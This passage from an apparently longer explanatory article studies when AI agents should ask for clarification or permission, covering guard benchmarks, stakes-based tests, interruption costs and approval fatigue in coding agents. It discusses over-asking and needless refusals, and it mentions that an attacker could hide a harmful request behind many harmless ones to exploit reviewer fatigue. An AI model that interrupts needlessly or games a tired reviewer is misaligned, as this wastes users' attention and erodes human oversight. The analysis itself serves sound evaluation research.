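| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.5% | 7.4% | 28.7% |
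| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.5% | 81.1% | 15.6% |

The two Claude models made almost the same share of correct decisions, but Opus 4.6 let through nearly twice as many actions that it should have asked about. Unlike the other models, Safety Sentry was trained on labels of the same kind, which partly explains its lead. On an email service left out of its training, Safety Sentry's over-ask rate rose to 16.5% and its under-ask rate to 7.7%.

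A guard that refused every action would score 0% on both of these rates, because it would never ask or execute. Chen and colleagues therefore also report how many harmful actions each guard refuses. A separate count of needless refusals would be useful too.

Deployers can make Safety Sentry ask more often by raising a single threshold. The threshold that minimized the sum of the two error rates was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. But a person chooses the threshold, so these results don't show that Safety Sentry assesses the stakes itself.

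Chen and colleagues also made paired records in which the action stays the same but a note about the user's attitude to risk changes the right decision. With the note, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 56.5%, while Safety Sentry's fell from 88.4% to 87.0%. These pairs test whether a guard follows a stated preference. To test whether it infers the stakes, an evaluator would have to vary the possible loss instead of the note.

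### A paired test of stakes

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether about 120 people would be more likely to ask a question when a mistake would be more serious. Participants imagined a friend's request that could refer to one, two or three things. A mistake would be either minor, like opening the wrong cabinet, or serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. They rated how likely they were to ask on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a second possibility raised the rating by about 20 points, while making the mistake more serious had a credible but much smaller effect of about 4.5 points.

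A test for agents could work as follows:

1. **Write pairs of equally ambiguous tasks.** The user asks the agent to delete "the old reports folder", and two folders fit. In one version, a backup makes a mistake easy to undo. In the other, the folders are the only copies. The agent can look up which is the case.
2. **Estimate p for each agent.** Run both versions several times without letting the agent ask, and pick at random which folder the user means each time. The share of wrong deletions is p. Without the random choice, an agent that always deletes the first folder would have a p of 0 or 1, depending only on which answer the tester had planted.
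3. **Allow questions.** Run the tasks again and record whether the agent asks about the folder before it deletes anything.
4. **Plot the asking rate against pL ÷ c.** A calibrated agent seldom asks below 1 and nearly always asks above it. A timid agent asks often on both sides, and an agent that ignores the stakes has the same asking rate on both versions of a pair.

Because the plot uses each agent's own p, a weak agent isn't called timid for asking about tasks it would often get wrong. The evaluator can then summarize the plot with two rates:

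over-asking rate = runs with a question where pL ÷ c < 1 ÷ all runs where pL ÷ c < 1

under-asking rate = runs without a question where pL ÷ c > 1 ÷ all runs where pL ÷ c > 1

Agent A from the start of this section has error rates of 0% on both measures, and Agent B has about 50% on both. If an agent asks at random, its two error rates add up to about 100%, however often it asks. An agent that asks selectively has a lower total. Ning and colleagues found that changing the instructions can merely replace one error with the other. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks, agents encouraged to ask questions asked many even on fully specified tasks, while a stricter instruction suppressed needed questions as well as unnecessary ones.

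Running each pair a second time with the possible loss stated in dollars would also help. If the agent asks more on the high-stakes version only when it sees the dollar figure, it can act on stakes but doesn't infer them. If it doesn't ask more even with the figure, it isn't using the information.

### What the test costs and where it can fail

Fifty pairs make 100 task versions. Each version is run 20 times to estimate p, 5 times to measure asking, and 5 more times with the loss stated, for a total of 3,000 runs per agent. If a run costs $1, that is $3,000 per agent. The evaluator also has to write the pairs, check that both versions in each pair are equally ambiguous, and give every agent the same way to ask questions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* reports that one model asked three times as often in one piece of software as in another, possibly because the first had a dedicated tool for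 questions.

Estimating p could take less work if one figure served for a whole group of similar tasks. In a study by You and colleagues, a simple program chose between a model's answer and an expert's about equally well whether it used the model's confidence on each question or the model's average accuracy. Agent tasks vary more than trivia questions, so an evaluator would need to check that an average works for them before relying on one.

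If an agent's true error rate is 30%, an estimate from 20 runs will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. This matters little if the evaluator chooses losses that put pL ÷ c well below or well above 1. But an agent with a 1% error rate will usually make no mistakes in 20 runs, so the estimate of p will be 0 and every question will look needless. The test therefore works best when guesses often fail, and reveals little about an agent that is nearly always right but could occasionally cause a disaster.

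Agreement between runs is a poor substitute for measuring errors, because an agent can make the same wrong guess every time. *CATWAY* (2026), which proposes a decision rule for robots controlled by language models, notes that ten samples from a model often all agree, so counting votes gives only a coarse measure of confidence.

Asking can't prevent some failures, such as picking the right folder but using the wrong command. The evaluator can measure how often these happen by running the tasks with the answer supplied, then subtract that rate from p. Real work may be harder than the test. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) warns that agents can look highly capable on benchmarks and do poorly on practical tasks. If so, the measured p would be too low, and the evaluation would count some needed questions as over-asking.

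The loss L is harder to measure because it can't be estimated from repeated runs. A rating out of 10, like the one Liang and colleagues used, ranks tasks but can't be compared with the cost of a question. Mistakes such as sending a private message to the wrong person have no obvious price. An evaluator can use pairs whose stakes differ by a factor of 100 or more, recalculate the two rates with every L ten times higher and ten times lower, and drop any pair whose right decision changes.

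Agents might also pass by reacting to alarming words. If every high-stakes task mentions "production" or "only copy", a model can learn to ask whenever those words appear, regardless of what could be lost. The test should include harmless tasks that use alarming words, such as one involving a disposable folder called "production-final", and high-stakes tasks that look routine.

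## When one interruption changes the cost of the next

Experiments on people suggest that some interruptions cost the user more than others, and that one interruption can change the cost of another. A fixed price per question ignores both effects. It makes ten interruptions cost ten times as much as one, whether the agent spreads them over a week or sends them all within an hour.

### Faster work and more stress

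In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, most of them German university students, play a human resources manager with a full inbox. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" in another room phoned or messaged them about every two minutes. In one of these sets the supervisor asked about personnel, the same topic as the emails, and in the other about unrelated things, such as how many hot dogs to buy for the company party.

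| | No interruptions | Same topic | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the emails (minutes) | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1–20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People finished the emails more than two minutes sooner when the supervisor kept interrupting them, not counting the time they spent on the supervisor's questions. There was no clear change in errors or politeness, but people felt more stressed, frustrated and pressed for time. Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect interruptions work faster and write less to make up for the time they will lose.

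An evaluator who priced these interruptions by the time they added to the main task would get a negative price, because people spent less time on the task but felt more stress. If the explanation is right, that stress came from the whole run of interruptions, so dividing it by their number wouldn't give the cost of a single one. The experiment used only one rate of interruption and lasted about 20 minutes per set, so it can't show how stress builds from the first question to the tenth, or whether people would get used to it.

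Most other studies have found that interruptions slow people down. *A Survey of Attention Management Systems in Ubiquitous Computing Environments* (2018) reports that in most earlier research, interrupted people took longer and made more errors, though one study it covers found these effects only when the interrupting task was complex enough. In *Do Interruptions Affect Quality of Work?*, 54 students outlined and wrote essays. Interruptions during either stage lowered the quality of the essays, but only interruptions during the writing reduced the number of words. The email study may have found no loss of quality because routine emails are easier to pick up again than a half-finished argument.

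### Estimating the cost of a particular moment

If the cost depends on what the user is doing, a program could try to estimate it from moment to moment. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, measured it as the number of dollars a person would pay to avoid a given interruption in a given state, such as concentrating alone or talking to a colleague. The program can't be sure which state the user is in, so it takes an average:

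expected cost of interruption = sum over all states of (probability of the state × cost of the interruption in that state)

For example, a phone call might cost someone $6 when they are concentrating and $1 when they aren't. If the program estimates a 70% chance that they are concentrating, the expected cost is 0.7 × $6 + 0.3 × $1 = $4.50.

The researchers filmed two people at their desks for five hours each. Both then watched their own videos and labeled the cost of an interruption during each stretch as low, medium or high. A program learned to predict these labels from signals such as the application in use, typing, the calendar, voices in the room and where the person was looking. It was right 73% of the time for the first person and 64% for the second, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing the most common label.

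Accuracy on a new day would probably be lower than these figures. The researchers cut the recordings into two-second slices and picked the test slices at random from the same hours as the training slices. The first person's label changed only 202 times in more than 9,000 slices, so most test slices had nearly identical neighbors in the training data.

The models also transferred badly from one person to another. When Horvitz and Apacible used one person's model to predict the other's labels, it was right only 28% or 32% of the time, depending on whose model they used, which is worse than guessing the most common label. A model trained on data from three people did better on these two, at 55% and 66%. An agent that has never worked with a user therefore has little basis for estimating how disruptive an interruption would be to that user, although data from other people would help.

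### Waiting for a pause

An agent may not need an accurate price if it can wait for a better moment. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, studied a policy that holds a message until the user is free or a deadline passes. In the same video data, high-cost stretches averaged 21 seconds for one person, a program manager, and 202 seconds for the other, a software developer. They also collected 4,803 busy spells, averaging 43 seconds, from 113 colleagues who had each defined which applications or conversations made them busy.

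For the two people in the videos, the researchers estimated that a message arriving during a busy stretch would wait about half the average stretch, or 11 seconds for one person and 101 for the other. This estimate is too low if stretches vary in length, because messages are more likely to arrive during long ones. Given the spread of lengths reported for the 113 colleagues, the average wait is about 53 seconds, which is longer than their average busy stretch. That is still a short delay for a task that takes an agent an hour.

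The policy weighs the cost of delay against the chance that the user is about to become free. If interrupting a busy user costs $2, and busy users become free at a steady rate, after 43 seconds on average, the agent should keep waiting as long as delay costs less than

$2 × 60 ÷ 43 ≈ $2.80 per minute.

This assumes that interrupting a free user costs nothing. In practice it costs something, but a smaller difference in cost between busy and free moments would only lower the limit. With a fixed price, the evaluation deducts the same amount whether the agent waits for a pause or interrupts a phone call.

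### When an answer comes too late

Waiting can also reduce the value of the answer if the agent keeps working on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this in more than 6,000 runs, using four models and 84 of the altered tasks from LHAW. The researchers inserted a user message containing the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the model normally took with full instructions. The agent was not allowed to ask for the detail.

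The table shows the share of cases solved at least once in three attempts. Goal information describes what the agent should produce, and input information identifies the data or file it should use.

| When the detail arrived | MCP-Atlas: goal | MCP-Atlas: input | SWE-Bench Pro: goal | SWE-Bench Pro: input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the instructions | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
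| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal after 10% of the task added 38 percentage points, but learning it after 30% added only 10, and after 70% nothing. These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark fell at the first or second action. Input information lost its value more slowly, possibly because agents could find part of it themselves by exploring. If each question subtracts 3 points, a question about the goal is well worth the user's time at the start of these tasks but not near the end.

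In Gulati and colleagues' results on SWE-Bench Pro, clarification helped even at the 90% mark. The missing detail raised the success rate by 25 points for goals and 12 for inputs, perhaps because an agent can still revise code late in the task. This contradicts the claim in their summary that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The strongest support for that claim comes from MCP-Atlas, where input information at the 90% mark lowered the success rate by 8 points, or about two cases out of 28. Each column rests on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences between rows mean little.

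A late answer can mean wasted work even if the agent recovers. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent wouldn't have taken rose from 0% when the answer came at the 10% mark to 22% when it came at the 90% mark. These figures are upper limits on the waste, since the agent may have learned something useful from some of those actions.

In a separate set of 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, the researchers let three models decide when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the best time, and questions about goals do look late, judging by the results on MCP-Atlas. But the timing of goal information made no reliable difference on TheAgentCompany, where agents usually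 failed even with full instructions.

These results conflict with the advice to wait for a pause. A minute is a short delay for a person, but an agent can take several actions in that time. The agent can avoid much of this conflict by asking early and doing work that doesn't depend on the answer while it waits.

### Several agents and one person

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* includes this option in its model, which has separate costs for notifications, answers, searches and delay. In the model, several agents share one person's attention. Each agent lacks one piece of information it needs, which it can look for in existing records or request from the person.

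An agent should sometimes ask sooner if it has other work to do. For example, suppose an agent has a 50% chance of finding the answer in the records, and one search will settle whether it is there. The person is available in half of all periods. Notifying the person, having them answer, and delaying the task by one period each cost 1, and a search costs 0.1. If the agent has nothing else to do, it should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the person answers 50% of the time.

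If the agent still has one step of other work, it should ask immediately. If the person is available, they can answer while the agent does that step. If they aren't, the agent searches in the meantime and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. The person now answers 75% of the time, because the agent withdraws the question only if they are away and the search succeeds. An evaluation that penalized questions but not delay would lower this agent's score for making the best choice.

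If the same agent cannot withdraw a question, its best policy is to search first, at an expected total cost of 3.60. Being able to withdraw a question lowers that cost to 3.55, even though the person answers more often.

### Two questions in the queue

Sharing a person also adds a cost that no single agent can see. Imagine that two agents have finished everything else and are waiting for answers from the same manager. The manager is available in half of all periods and answers one question at a time, so each answer takes two periods on average. Every period of delay costs 4 for the first task and 1 for the second. The cost of waiting is:

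- **Urgent question first:** 4 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 12
- **Other question first:** 1 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 18
- **A separate manager for each task:** 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 10

With the better order, sharing the manager adds 12 − 10 = 2. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* calls this the pairwise price of shared attention. When both agents can only wait, the price equals the smaller of their delay costs divided by the chance that the person is available, here 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.

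This price depends on what else is in the queue, and it is 0 when the queue is empty. If ten questions are already waiting and every task has a delay cost of 1, an eleventh adds 2 for its own answer and 2 for each question ahead of it, or 22 in all. The manager may take no longer to read and answer the eleventh question than the first.

One might hope to give each question a priority based on its own task and have the manager answer the highest first. The paper proves that no such score always gives the best order. Its counterexample has three tasks and a manager who is always available but can answer only one question per period:

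| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that the records contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B, answering A first gives a total expected cost of 6.100, and answering B first gives 6.135, so A should go first. Adding C makes it better to answer B first, at a cost of 7.360 rather than 7.650, because A's agent will probably find its answer in the records while the manager deals with B, which leaves the manager free for C. The order reverses even though A and B have not changed, so no score computed from each task alone could produce both orders.

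Computing the best plan exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. The paper therefore proposes a pairwise coordination policy, which solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, then estimates the total future cost by adding the single-task costs and the pairwise prices. In each period, the policy chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost. The estimate is exact when at most two tasks still need an answer. If only the person can supply the missing information, the policy's cost is at most twice the optimum.

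The researchers tested the policy on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks. Its cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible. It reduced cost by 18% compared with always asking the most urgent question first, 31% compared with asking in random order, and 29% compared with searching once and then asking.

Those three rules are crude, however. The saving over a policy that planned each task sensibly but ignored the other tasks was only 1.1%, so most of the 18–31% came from choosing well between searching and asking rather than from pricing the queue. The queue mattered more in larger groups, and the saving over that policy rose to 12.1% with 48 tasks. Pairwise prices would help someone who supervises dozens of agents but are probably unnecessary for someone who supervises three.

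A small trial with language-model agents on purchasing tasks had similar results. A script played the manager. When searching was expensive, the pairwise policy saved 11% compared with ignoring the queue if the manager was available in a quarter of all periods, but it saved nothing if the manager was always available. The 11% figure is uncertain because it averages only ten groups of tasks, whose results varied widely.

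In the model, the person answers only one question per period and always answers correctly. A real manager who sits down to answer one question might answer four more in the same sitting, so the later ones would cost less. The manager might also become inattentive after the fortieth question.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command, and their responses give some evidence on attention over a long session. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do object to some kinds of request.

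Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who coded in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text was different. The request was rejected by 143 testers, or 13.6%. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

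Anthropic used these figures to justify a product change that reduced the number of approval requests, so it had an interest in showing that people review such requests badly. The testers also had less reason to be careful than developers protecting their own code. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, but its direction fits earlier research in which people paid less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure.

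Participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues rejected a far larger share of unsafe actions (45% when given only a short description), but half of the requests they saw were unsafe. People may look harder when problems are common. If so, each harmless request an agent adds makes the user less watchful, both by tiring them and by teaching them that requests are nearly always safe.

### How needless requests weaken needed ones

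If a reviewer catches a mistake only with probability r, a confirmation request is worth

r × p × L.

Deleting the only copy of some records had an expected loss p × L of $500. With the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, a confirmation is worth 0.17 × $500 = $85 early in a session and 0.05 × $500 = $25 after 50 requests, both far above its $2 cost. For the non-refundable flight, which had an expected loss of $20, the value falls from $3.40 to $1. The agent should therefore ask about the flight early in the session but not after 50 requests, when a confirmation is worth less than it costs.

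One agent might ask only about the deletion, while another also asks about 50 harmless actions before it.

| | Asks once | Asks 51 times |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the user's attention | $2 | $102 |
| Loss prevented by the confirmation | $85 | $25 |
| Net benefit | $83 | −$77 |

A constant price of $2 per request accounts for the $100 difference in attention but not for the $60 difference in protection. If the 50 harmless requests caused the whole decline in protection, each added an average of $1.20 to the cost. That extra cost depends on what happens later in the session. It would be $2.40 per request if two such deletions followed, and nothing if the rest of the session were harmless. An agent therefore can't know the full cost of a needless question when it asks, and neither can an evaluator who scores each question separately.

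Users may also stop the requests altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. r is 0 for any request this suppresses. Some of these users may have trusted the agent, so fatigue may not account for all of them.

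Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to study how often an agent should ask for review when the reviewer gets tired. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Another program rates the risk of 125 actions and sends the riskier ones to the reviewer. When the reviewer's reliability started to fall after 25 reviews, sending every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one harmful request behind dozens of harmless ones.

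This result follows from Turan's assumption about how reviewers tire, so it doesn't show how real people behave. The starting point is also optimistic, since Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. A benchmark could still model a reviewer who tires, using catch rates from experiments on people. If an agent asked about everything, the reviewer would then miss more dangerous commands, and the agent's score would reflect those misses.

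Fatigue also makes approvals a poor guide to what the user wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission requests from coding agents. How closely practitioners checked the agent's work depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. The researchers advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign of a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue.

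A calculation supports this advice. If one request in 100 is dangerous, and a tired reviewer approves 95% of the dangerous requests and 98% of the harmless ones, about 0.97% of the approved requests are dangerous, compared with 1% before the review. An agent that took those approvals as evidence of its good judgment would lower its estimate of p and ask less often, even though the reviewer had checked almost nothing.
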